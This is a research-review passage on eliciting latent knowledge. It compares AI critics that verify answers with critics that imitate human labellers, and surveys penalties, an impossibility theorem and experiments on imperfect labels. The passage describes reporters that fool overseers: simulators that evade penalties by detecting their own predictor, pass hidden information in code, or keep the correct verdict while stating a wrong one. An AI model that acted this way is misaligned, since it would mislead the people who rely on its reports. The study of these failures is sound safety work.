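The proposal uses a single model with two outputs, or heads. One head answers as a direct translator and the other as a human simulator.

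1. The first stage specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model at random, over and over, until the two heads agree on the training questions. Without the agreement test, this would take N/2 bits.

The heads agree only if the people in the world model use language correctly. Christiano assumes that guessing at people is as good a way of arriving at correct language as guessing at translation rules, so that a random filling passes the test with probability 2^−10,000. The test then saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

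(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000,

the same as for the human simulator alone.

Christiano removes the simulator's advantage, without giving the direct translator one, by adding labels from a careful process that catches some of the ordinary labeller's mistakes. The first head must match all of these labels, which rules out a simulator of the ordinary labeller. The agreement test uses only questions the ordinary labeller gets right. The main combinations compare as follows.

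| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by the test | Total beyond N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Simulator of ordinary labeller | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Direct translator | Simulator of careful process | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Simulator of careful process | Simulator of careful process | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Simulator of careful process | Simulator of ordinary labeller | 3,000 | At most 1,000 | At least 2,000 |
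| Direct translator | Direct translator | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

In the shortest combination, the first head, which is the one developers would use, is a direct translator. But the margin is only 1,000 bits and depends on the assumption that the two simulators would often agree by chance. If they agreed rarely enough to save 2,500 bits, that pair would be the shortest, with a total of 500 bits. Christiano called the assumptions behind this calculation "somewhat-heroic".

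The proposal has a more basic weakness, which Hubinger (2021) worked out with Christiano in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The test doesn't have to be agreement between the heads, so a human simulator can use the first stage to specify a different test and get its savings from that. For example, it can require the world model to be logically consistent, which most random world models aren't, and to predict one part of each training input from another. A world model that passes already contains much of what it needs, so the saving is enormous. A direct translator could add the same test, but the test might already specify how people use language, in which case requiring the heads to agree would save nothing more.

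Hubinger tried to prevent this by applying the test to all possible inputs instead of the training data. People can't answer every possible question correctly, so the test has to exempt questions they wouldn't understand. The second stage can then fill in people who understand nothing, which exempts every question. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem. A test this easy to pass saves almost no bits, so the direct translator again takes about as many bits to specify as it did originally.

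### Applying the argument to critics

The simplicity argument is that a language model trained to criticise answers will learn to imitate human critics because imitating is simpler than checking. This requires that the model already predicts human critics well and that connecting its verdict to that prediction takes few bits. It also requires that training finds short solutions and that the training data don't distinguish checking from imitating.

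Pretraining makes it plausible that the model predicts critics well, but to predict a competent critic on fresh problems, it may have to do the critic's check. Whether a program that simulates the critic is shorter than one that verifies the answer depends on the critic's errors. A hasty reader skips the addition in the bat-and-ball problem, so a simulator of that reader is shorter than a verifier. A strict teacher might do every step of the check but also reject any solution that skips a line of working. A simulator of this teacher is longer than a verifier because it needs the whole check plus the rule about skipped lines.

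Connecting the verdict to a predicted critic probably takes few bits. A language model's output is already a prediction of what someone would write, and singling out one kind of critic among a million takes only 20 bits. However, connecting the verdict to a check may also take few bits. Most of Christiano's 10,000 bits go toward relating the world model to human language, and pretraining has already taught a language model how people use phrases such as "sign error". If the model also contains a computation that detects sign errors (researchers have found consistency checks that take little computation in some small models), fine-tuning only has to connect the two. Suppose this takes 50 bits, compared with 20 for the predicted critic. Three labels that contradict the simulator, at 10 bits each, would then cancel the 30-bit gap.

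Hubinger considered the same possibility for question-answering and found it very plausible that a world model containing people would supply most of the language a direct translator needs. But he described two cases in which it wouldn't. In the first, the model represents people as collections of neurons, and their language may be too hard to extract and reuse. This seems unlikely for a model trained on text. The second case is more worrying for critics. A model of how people use language may include their mistakes, and the shortest way to reuse it may be to copy the mistakes too. If reviewers in the training text often call unusual but valid proofs "wrong", a critic that borrows their use of the word may also reject those proofs.

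Written critiques complicate the comparison further because a true objection can be worded in many ways. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that predicting a person's choice of words takes a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. A verifier trained to copy human critiques therefore needs a model of the critic anyway, if only to match the style. In reply, Christiano suggested teaching the model to recognise when one answer is clearly worse than another, instead of training it to imitate. A bare verdict avoids most of this problem because it has hardly any wording to predict.

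Surface imitation may have a shorter description than either verification or simulation. If a cue such as length takes 50 bits to specify and matches 90% of the labels, encoding the labels takes about 0.47 more bits per label on average. Verification and simulation match every label, so they require almost no extra bits. Using Christiano's figures for those two, the cue gives the shortest total description for up to roughly 2,000 labels. Beyond that, the human simulator's total is shorter, and beyond about 21,000 labels the verifier's total is also shorter than the cue's. A critic trained on little data may therefore learn a surface cue instead of verification or simulation.

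When an answer key or a proof checker corrects human mistakes, the training data do separate verification from simulation. Where the mistakes stay in the labels, they favour a simulator only if the model can predict them. In Christiano's example, a labeller counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is hidden from view. If the model doesn't know about the chair either, the wrong label does little harm. For a code critic, the harmful labels are those where the model could have found the bug and could also have predicted that the reviewer would miss it.

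### The simplicity bias of neural networks

The remaining premise is that training finds short solutions. Researchers have measured a bias toward simple functions in neural networks, but their measure of simplicity differs from the bit counts above.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, examined what a network computes before any training, when its parameters are random. The probability of getting a particular function f satisfies the bound

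P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) measures the function's complexity and a and b are constants. Complex functions are therefore exponentially unlikely, much as they are under a prior of 2^−L(H).

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether this bias explains why trained networks do well on new data. Their networks learned yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. Such a function has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes it completely. For K they used a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is low when a string keeps repeating earlier patterns.

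Each network trained on 64 inputs until it made no errors, and was then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test half. The networks generalised well when the true function was simple and poorly when it was very complex.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias towards simple functions by giving one type of network much larger random starting parameters. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and the weakened bias was too small to offset the number of complex ones. This network usually settled on functions more complex than the true one and made many more errors on simple targets. In networks with ReLU units, a very common type, the starting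 parameters barely affected the bias. The experiments therefore support the premise that training favours simple functions, although the strength of the bias depends on the network.

But "simple" here describes the pattern of a function's outputs, while Christiano's bit counts measure the length of the instructions that produce them. The two can differ widely. For example, a good pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output looks patternless, and as Valle-Pérez and colleagues note, nobody expects a neural network to learn to predict that output.

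For a critic, the difference could work against verification. "Redo the subtraction and compare" is a short instruction, but the verdict it produces can flip when a single digit changes. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, mentions work showing that infinitely wide networks favour functions that are robust to changes in the input. A critic that judges an answer by its general look is robust in this way, and so is one that simulates a reader who wouldn't notice the changed digit. The paper itself found a bias towards low-entropy functions, which give the same output for most inputs. A critic with this bias would approve nearly everything or reject nearly everything.

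These results come from small networks with random starting parameters, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pretrained language model. Pretraining can make it easy for fine-tuning to reach a check that would be very improbable in a random network. It also makes predictions of human critics easy to reach, so the measured bias doesn't show which of the two fine-tuning will produce.

### How the gap may change as models grow

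Christiano's illustration gives the human simulator a fixed advantage. In the vault report, Christiano and colleagues argue that the advantage could depend on the predictor's size. In the report's setup, the human simulator has to contain its own model of a human, so it may be longer than the direct translator when the predictor is small. But its length depends only on the human, while the direct translator has to connect the predictor's concepts with human ones and may get longer as the predictor grows.

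Christiano and colleagues give the example of a reporter that counts the people in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the direct translator needs a rule for telling which objects are people. If the predictor represents molecules, the translator must also work out which molecules form an object. If it represents atoms or fields, the translator needs still more steps. The simulator doesn't become more complex, because it works from the video and the human's way of interpreting it. They concede that this example can't be extended indefinitely, since physics has only so many levels, but they expect other mismatches to have a similar effect.

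Readers of the report disputed the claim that the simulator's complexity stays fixed. One objection was that the human being simulated has AI assistants, and more computing power for the predictor also means more powerful assistants, so the human becomes more complex to simulate. Christiano agreed that something like this happens, but suggested that there may be a limit to how complex a person's best understanding can become. The assistants may also share their parameters with the predictor, in which case they add little to the simulator's description.

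In another exchange, Christiano suggested that the translator might grow without limit and still be a small fraction of the predictor's length, for example 0.1%. Learning both together would then be hardly more difficult than learning the predictor alone. That is encouraging for building a translator, but it doesn't make the translator simpler than the simulator, because 0.1% of a trillion-bit predictor is a billion bits, and the simulator in Christiano's illustration takes 1,000.

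How far this applies to a critic depends on what it criticises. A more capable model doesn't need a longer translation to report that 37 minus 13 isn't 26. It is more likely to need one when it judges research or software using concepts that people lack. Even then, a bare verdict is easier to translate than a critique, because it only requires translating the concept of correctness, while a critique also has to relate each flaw to something the reader understands.

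### Penalising the simulator

If a human simulator is simpler to learn, developers could add a penalty for it to the training loss. Christiano and colleagues considered several such penalties and, for each, looked for a plausible case where training would still produce a human simulator.

A penalty on computation time looked promising to Christiano and colleagues. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to reconstruct everything the human would infer from the video, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The penalty fails if the human's inferences are easy, because the simulator's running time is then constant, while the translator may have to use more and more of the predictor as it grows. They thought that a training set with sufficiently hard inference problems might still give the translator the advantage.

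Penalising a critic's computation time could easily backfire by favouring imitation over checking. A model judging a new proof may have no verdict to reuse, and working through the proof takes many more steps than predicting that a hasty reader will approve it.

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising inconsistency between answers to related questions. In the vault, one could compare two nearly identical thefts, only one of which leaves a visible clue. A reporter that reports only the visible theft is probably simulating a human. For a code critic, one could plant the same bug in two programs, only one of which produces an error message. But if training rewards consistency, a simulator can learn to predict which combinations of answers a person would find consistent. They suspected that a successful strategy of this kind always exists, though they thought their argument was far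 from conclusive and that finding the strategy might take more computation than answering honestly.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which produced the vault report, held a contest for further ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexamples that defeat them. The first two rows below come from the vault report and the others from the contest.

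| Reward the reporter for | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Using only early steps of the predictor's computation | The simulator has to wait for the finished video | If a thief tampers with the camera first, it is clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the thief will take the diamond |
| Failing when attached to other predictors | The translator relies on one predictor's details, and the simulator needs only its video | A simulator can recognise its own predictor and output nonsense with any other |
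| Giving answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | Only the translator's answers differ between a real diamond and a perfect fake | A simulator can use the internal state as a source of randomness and pick any story that fits the video |
| Giving answers that help another AI | True answers carry useful information | The reporter can pass on information in code, through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle |
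| Changing its answers gradually | The simulator's answer jumps when tampering becomes too fast for the camera | A predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Working from a compressed version of the predictor's state | Compression could remove what the simulator needs to predict human beliefs | An efficient compression may keep only what a person would believe, including the errors |

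Several of these counterexamples require elaborate simulators, and some rely on additional pessimistic assumptions. For instance, Alignment Research Center notes that the compression in the last row might require too much computation. A penalty that fails in the worst case may still work in most training runs. But the counterexamples all arise because a simulator that needs much less computation than the direct translator has room for the extra machinery needed to evade a penalty.

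### An impossibility theorem

The arguments so far depend on which solution is simpler. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion without comparing description lengths. It represents training as a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables affect which others, what information a decision can use and what earns a reward. An agent answers a question. An evaluator forms its own best guess about the truth, and the agent earns 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

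An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable. "Evaluation simulator" is a broader term for the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each one.

Friedl and colleagues first prove that, under some technical conditions, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the evaluator wrongly approves "the ball costs 10 cents" 90% of the time. An agent that rejects the answer earns 0.1 on average and one that approves it earns 0.9, so every robustly capable agent approves it. Random slips on one answer in ten don't have this effect, because the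 correct verdict is still the best guess about what the evaluator will decide.

The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels, which are all correct, and is later given code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The proof compares an agent that aims to state the truth with an "evaluation simulator", which aims to match the evaluator. The same answers are optimal for both agents in every training situation, so both are robustly capable, but their optimal answers differ outside training. A training method that doesn't favor one robustly capable agent over another may therefore produce the evaluation simulator, even with perfect feedback.

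The model behind the theorem leaves out two difficulties that a real critic faces. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so no translation is needed. The problem they identify therefore remains even if the direct translator's 10,000 bits fall to zero. They also assume that agents make the best possible use of what they know, which leaves out the difficulty of checking a proof. A real critic may give a wrong verdict because the check was too difficult for it, a failure the theorem doesn't cover.

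The theorem relies mostly on the assumption of indifference. By the paper's definition, a training method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong. When both agents earn the maximum reward, the outcome depends on the inductive bias of training, which is its tendency to favor some of the solutions that fit the data over others. The theorem holds whether that bias makes the simulator 2^9,000 times more likely than the honest agent or very unlikely, as long as the developers can't rule the simulator out.

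## What models learn when the human labels are wrong

Experiments can show whether training tends to produce a verifier or a human simulator. The most direct test uses answers that the labeller misjudges, such as "the ball costs 10 cents", because the two kinds of critic give opposite verdicts on them.

This wrong-label test works only if the model can check the answer. A model that can't do the arithmetic might approve 10 cents without imitating a human labeller. The labeller's mistakes also have to follow some pattern, because a model can't learn to predict random ones. Some researchers put the mistakes into the training labels and see whether the model repeats them. Others train on correct labels and then test the model on questions that people tend to get wrong.

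### Holding out one kind of question

Christiano proposed an early version of the test in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Developers have a model that has learned to predict English and French text, and they want it to answer English questions about French sentences. They can look up grammar in a textbook and word meanings in a dictionary, but they can't judge tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. So they train the model on questions about grammar and meaning, then ask it about tone. The model must have learned something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word of a French text. Bilingual speakers who took no part in labelling tone then grade its answers.

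Poor answers about tone might only show that tone is harder than grammar. Christiano therefore suggested comparing two models on the same subject, after training only one of them on it.

He guessed that the model would fail after this training alone, and proposed adding a reward for plausible answers about tone. People who can't read French can still tell that "en colère means 'angry'" doesn't answer the question of whether the author is angry. With this reward, a model that does well in training either answers truthfully or makes things up convincingly.

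Christiano didn't expect a model like GPT-3 to learn to "tell humans what they want to hear", and thought it would fail for more ordinary reasons first. He also worried that the experiment was too easy, because honest answers about French sentences resemble pretraining text and convincing nonsense doesn't. This advantage would disappear on questions that no human can answer. A model that plays StarCraft but has never read about it would make a better subject. He put the chance of a strong positive result with French at about 50%.

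Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran experiments of this type in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They trained the language model LLaMA-30B to pick the better of two responses to one kind of instruction, then tested it on a different kind. They built 69 combinations of training and test material.

Many of the results look like evidence of a general skill at judging responses. A model trained to judge answers to Python programming problems judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

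Clymer and colleagues then wrote test questions on which a good judge and a humanlike one would disagree. Some came from the cognitive reflection test, which includes the bat-and-ball puzzle. Others offered an incentive to disobey the instruction, for example by asking for an answer that isn't in capital letters while mentioning a $100 payment for using capitals. The trained models often preferred the response that would earn the payment. They also favoured answers that repeated common misconceptions, and preferred accurate answers even when the instruction asked for an inaccurate one.

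Lack of ability explains little of this. When Clymer and colleagues trained the model on a few hundred examples of the test material, its accuracy came close to 100% in most cases, although the training may have taught it some of that ability.

The trained model's choices matched a simple rule more often than they matched the correct answers. The rule picks whichever response the pretrained model assigns higher probability, and the trained model agreed with it on 70% of the test examples but was right on only 66%. Models trained on data where the rule was more accurate were only slightly more likely to share its mistakes, which gives little support to the explanation that models learn the rule because it works in training. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that training draws on features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, but they call their evidence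 for this weak.

These mistakes don't fit a human simulator very well either. A person asked whether a response obeyed the instruction would notice the capital letters and mark it down. The trained model's preference looks more like a prediction of what someone offered $100 would write than like a human critic's judgment.

Larger models did better when the new material was only different or harder, but on average they did no better on the questions written to expose humanlike errors, and their mistakes overlapped more with those of the probable-text rule. The largest model had only about ten times as many parameters as the smallest, though, and all of them are now old. Methods that read the model's hidden states instead of retraining it helped somewhat, but on 6 of the 15 hardest combinations the best of them did about as well as guessing or worse.

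### Random slips and systematic errors

Clymer and colleagues' training labels were mostly correct. When the labels contain mistakes, the effect depends on whether the model can predict them.

Suppose a labeller reviews 1,000 flawed solutions and wrongly approves 200 of them. The 200 mistakes could be random lapses in concentration, or they could be all the solutions with a sign error, because the labeller never notices sign errors. The labels are 80% correct either way, but a critic trained on them would score best by rejecting every flawed solution in the first case and by approving the ones with sign errors in the second.

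| | Random slips | Missed sign errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of a critic that gives "flawed" a probability of 0.8 every time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lowest average loss that any critic can reach on new solutions | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right verdicts per 1,000 from the critic with the lowest loss | 1,000 | 800 |

When the labeller makes random slips, the best critic still gives "flawed" the higher probability on every solution, so it is right more often than the labeller who trained it. If the labeller instead misses sign errors, a critic can reduce its loss to zero by learning to approve solutions that contain them, which makes it exactly as accurate as the labeller.

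Hiring more labellers helps only with random errors. If three people each mislabel 20% of the solutions independently, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. If all three mislabel the same 20% because they overlook sign errors, the vote is still wrong on 20%.

Whether an error is learnable also depends on the model. The same labels might mislead a strong model that can recognise the pattern in the mistakes, but they might do little harm to a weaker model that can't.

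### Strong students with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the effect of imperfect labels at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the fallible human. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. A second copy of the larger model trained on correct labels, to show what it could do with perfect supervision. Their main measure was the

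performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the copy trained on correct labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that loses nothing from the bad labels scores 1.

In one experiment, a stronger vision model was trained on labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier that labelled 56.6% of images correctly. The stronger model reached 64.2% accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct labels. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, or 41.5%.

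Most of the experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, they usually recovered about 10%.

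The ChatGPT task is the closest of the three to criticism, but its "correct" labels are human preferences. A student that recovered the whole gap would be better at predicting those preferences, but wouldn't necessarily be better at checking answers. The language and chess tasks are therefore more informative about verification.

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and a student agrees with it on 85, the student must have repeated at least 15 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right on all three kinds of task, often noticeably so.

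Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with copying. If a question has only two possible answers and is hard enough that both models get it wrong, they will give the same wrong answer. Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once. The test questions stayed the same, so the student was probably starting to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later supported this with a mathematical analysis. It attributes the main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective,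 and warns against training the student for too long.

Larger student models repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because the larger models had more capacity to fit the labels and training rewarded them for doing so. They suggest that a pretrained model has trouble fitting a smaller model's errors, at least with limited data.

They also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. But the method reinforces whatever predictions the student already favours, and on some tasks it made little difference or made results worse.

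Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters by making artificial labels with the same number of errors in different patterns. Student models often kept improving throughout training when the errors were on random examples, but they learned errors on the longest examples much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues then made copying as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, as in "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" On average, the students now recovered 0.2% of the gap, down from about 20%. With the reward for confidence, they recovered 4.6%, down from about 80%. The students were as capable as before, so their earlier success depended on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to predict.

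These results are less reassuring about human labellers, because pretraining text contains a vast amount of human error and very little of any particular small classifier's output. Burns and colleagues name this as a major difference between their experiments and the problem they want to solve, since future models may be very good at imitating people. A language model has had many chances to learn a hasty reader's mistake of approving "10 cents".

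### A judge that is wrong about fruit

In *Tall Tales at Different Scales* (2023), Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues trained a judge to decide whether answers to questions about short passages were true, but reversed every label on questions about fruit. The judge therefore learned to approve false answers about fruit and true answers about everything else. The researchers then trained other models to give answers the judge approved, varying the share of fruit questions from none to all.

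The larger models were better at limiting their false answers to fruit, and they needed fewer fruit questions to learn to do so. This may be compatible with the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes, because a small model's mistakes are scattered and hard to predict, and a more capable model may be worse at fitting them. "Reverse the answer if the question is about fruit" is a short rule, which a more capable model may be better at spotting.

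Some models still read the passages correctly while giving false answers. When the passage described apples as low in potassium, a version of GPT-3.5 answered that they had a lot, and when it described them as high in potassium, the model answered that they were a poor source. The model had to use the passage to contradict it both times. Other cases were less clear. The same model answered that bananas are green regardless of the passage, and when asked to suggest something yellow, it chose a banana in one scenario and an apple in another. Hofstätter and colleagues collected these examples by hand, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

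The training also affected self-critique. Hofstätter and colleagues showed the models a question with an answer, asked "Are you sure?", and forced them to reply yes or no. GPT-3.5 trained without fruit questions tended to stand by true answers and withdraw false ones. When trained only on fruit questions, it tended to withdraw true answers and stand by false ones on every topic. When trained on a mixture, it did this mainly for fruit questions. The training had not included any requests to reconsider an answer. Smaller models replied more or less at random.

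If a model stands by false answers and withdraws true ones, its verdicts still depend on whether the answers are correct. By the definition used here, it may be verifying the answers and then reporting what the faulty judge would approve. A low truthfulness score therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped checking.

Models trained only on fruit questions also gave false answers about other topics. On a test in which half the questions were not about fruit, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters was truthful 14.83% of the time. Adding two correctly answered non-fruit questions to the prompt raised this to 47.65%. The same two examples raised GPT-3.5's rate from 13.32% to 26.55%. The models had kept at least part of their ability to answer correctly, although it was harder to restore in GPT-3.5, the larger model.

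The experiment shows that models can learn a labeller's blind spot when it is easy to describe, such as reversing every verdict on one topic. Human labellers rarely make mistakes that simple. The supervisors in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had blind spots that were hard to describe, and most human blind spots probably fall somewhere between the two.

### Right for Alice, wrong for Bob

A model that reproduces a labeller's mistakes may still contain the correct verdict, or may have lost it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained each of eight language models separately on twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a fixed, mistaken rule when it contained the name Bob.

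| Question | When Bob's label is "yes" | What the model needs to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sum right? | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one | The true sum, then one more step |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | The proposed answer appears in the accompanying passage | A search for matching words |
| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words | A search for listed words |
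| Did this person write the book? | The first name is right | The true author's first name |

Bob approves 12 + 34 = 56 because the true sum is 46. A model can't reliably predict his verdicts on sums without working out the right answers, so simulating his mistakes there requires fully checking each sum. On reviews and science questions, a model can match Bob's verdicts without understanding the text, because he relies on surface cues.

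Mallen and colleagues trained probes on these models' hidden states, using only prompts with Alice. In those prompts the correct verdict and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned to track either one. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob, where the two differ. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the correct verdict. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% when it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead.

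The models often held the correct verdict while stating Bob's, like the human simulator in the vault example. This counts as verification only if the correct verdict helped cause the stated one. It probably did for sums, because Bob's rule starts from the true answer. For reviews, the output could come entirely from the word search.

The design makes it easier than usual for a model to retain the correct verdict, because each model also trained on Alice's labels, which rewarded correct answers. A critic trained only on faulty labels would get no such reward. Several of the question sets also concern whether Bob *thinks* something is true, so a model that gives Bob's mistaken answer is correctly reporting his belief. On two of the twelve sets, the models had trouble learning the wrong labels.

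Later work has tried to extract information that models leave out of their answers. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training examples or its prompt. Mallen and colleagues had supplied the correct labels directly, through Alice, but this model had to infer the secret from the hints. Cywiński and colleagues recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the outside probe with a second persona, trained into the model, that reports what the first one leaves out. *MechELK* (2026) still tests methods on quirky models, but it adds questions that ordinary models trained on human text tend to answer falsely, and it counts false alarms, in which a method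 reports hidden knowledge that isn't there. These changes make the extraction problem more realistic, but they don't establish how often ordinary training on human labels produces a critic that withholds a correct verdict. Researchers deliberately created the gap between knowledge and output in the quirky models and the secret-word model, and an ordinary model's false answer may only mean that it doesn't know the true one.

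### Finding flaws that reviewers passed over

In all of these experiments, researchers had the correct answers before they began. In a security audit, however, a model examines code whose flaws nobody has fully listed, and people can test its objections afterwards.

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that the security firm Calif found the first in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, said it found the flaws independently some weeks later, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted, but the flaws were real and PHP had to fix them.

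Finding such flaws counts against the idea that models only repeat verdicts from their training data. People had read and used this code for years without treating it as an emergency, so a critic that predicted the usual reviewer's verdict would have let it pass. The objections also didn't depend on convincing a rater, because whether a program has a flaw is a matter of fact.

Humans did know about one of the flaws, however. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that it was raised in a 2024 security audit. PHP's maintainers disagreed about how to fix it, knew of no way to exploit it seriously, and repeatedly put the work off. According to the PHP Foundation, the 2026 reports made its full impact clear. If any of the earlier discussion was in the models' training data, it could have shown them where to look, but a model that copied the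 maintainers' judgment would have concluded that the fix could wait.

The models' contribution is also hard to separate from that of the people using them. Calif itself gives more weight to knowing PHP's history than to the choice of model, and says that no model can yet find every bug from simple prompts. Greig reports that Calif credited another researcher with first discovering the vulnerability. A model might have relied on surface imitation, flagging the code only because it resembled code that had caused trouble before, and left the verification to the researchers.

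As with CriticGPT's catches, we can't tell from these finds how many false objections came with them. The flaws are less likely to be lucky picks from a long list, because OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits found the same ones in their own audits. But some of the teams used the same model, so their results aren't fully independent.

Even if a model did most of an audit, it could have done so by imitating human methods. Published accounts of old security flaws give the verdict and also describe how an auditor chose a suspicious passage, worked out what the program would do with unusual input, and tested the idea. A model that predicts each of these steps can apply them to new code and reach a verdict that nobody has written down, just as a child who copies a teacher's method of long division can divide numbers the teacher never tried.

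A model that carries out an auditor's steps correctly is both imitating the auditor and verifying the code. Only flaws that expert auditors' methods regularly miss could distinguish verification from imitation. The PHP flaws can't serve as that test, because skilled people could recognise them and in one case had noticed the problem two years earlier.

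## How models compute a check internally

The computation that produces a model's objection is better evidence of whether the model checked the answer than the objection's wording is. Some researchers have traced the parts of a model that make it output "valid" or "invalid", and for simple arithmetic they can say what those parts compare.

### Finding causes by swapping activity

A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes on two small models could recover both the model's own answer to a sum and the true answer. Detectors trained on the same hidden states predicted whether the model was right with over 90% accuracy in deeper layers. These findings are correlational, so the model's verdict on an answer may not depend on that information.

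Activation patching tests which internal activity causes a model's output by copying activity from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model judges short solutions to a problem in which Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The test takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and answers "invalid". The researcher saves the activity of its components, such as its attention heads.
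2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and answers "valid".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activity of one component with its saved activity from the clean run.

The "clean" prompt here is, confusingly, the one with the mistake. It is called clean because it produces the behaviour under study, which is catching an error.

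If the patched run moves towards "invalid", the component carries something that causes the objection. Researchers often measure the size of the effect as

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is a margin, here the score of "invalid" minus the score of "valid". If the margin is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is 3/6, so this component alone restores half of the difference.

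Patching every connection in a model separately takes a long time, so many studies estimate the effects instead. They multiply the change in a component's activity between two runs by the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes with that activity. If the activity differs by 2 and the margin rises by 0.5 per unit, the estimated effect is 1. Estimates for the whole model require two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The connections with the largest estimated effects form a candidate circuit, a small set of components that together cause a behaviour. Researchers then disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the margin remains.

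*COMPASS* (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry a signal of correctness to a model's output. It found that very few heads had a causal effect, although many more encoded the signal.

However, patching shows only that a component carries some difference between two prompts, not which difference. The two prompts about Jane differ both in whether the equation is right and in whether the two totals match, so a head that responds to either difference would pass the test. Telling these heads apart requires a prompt in which the equation is wrong but the totals still match.

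### A check that compares digits

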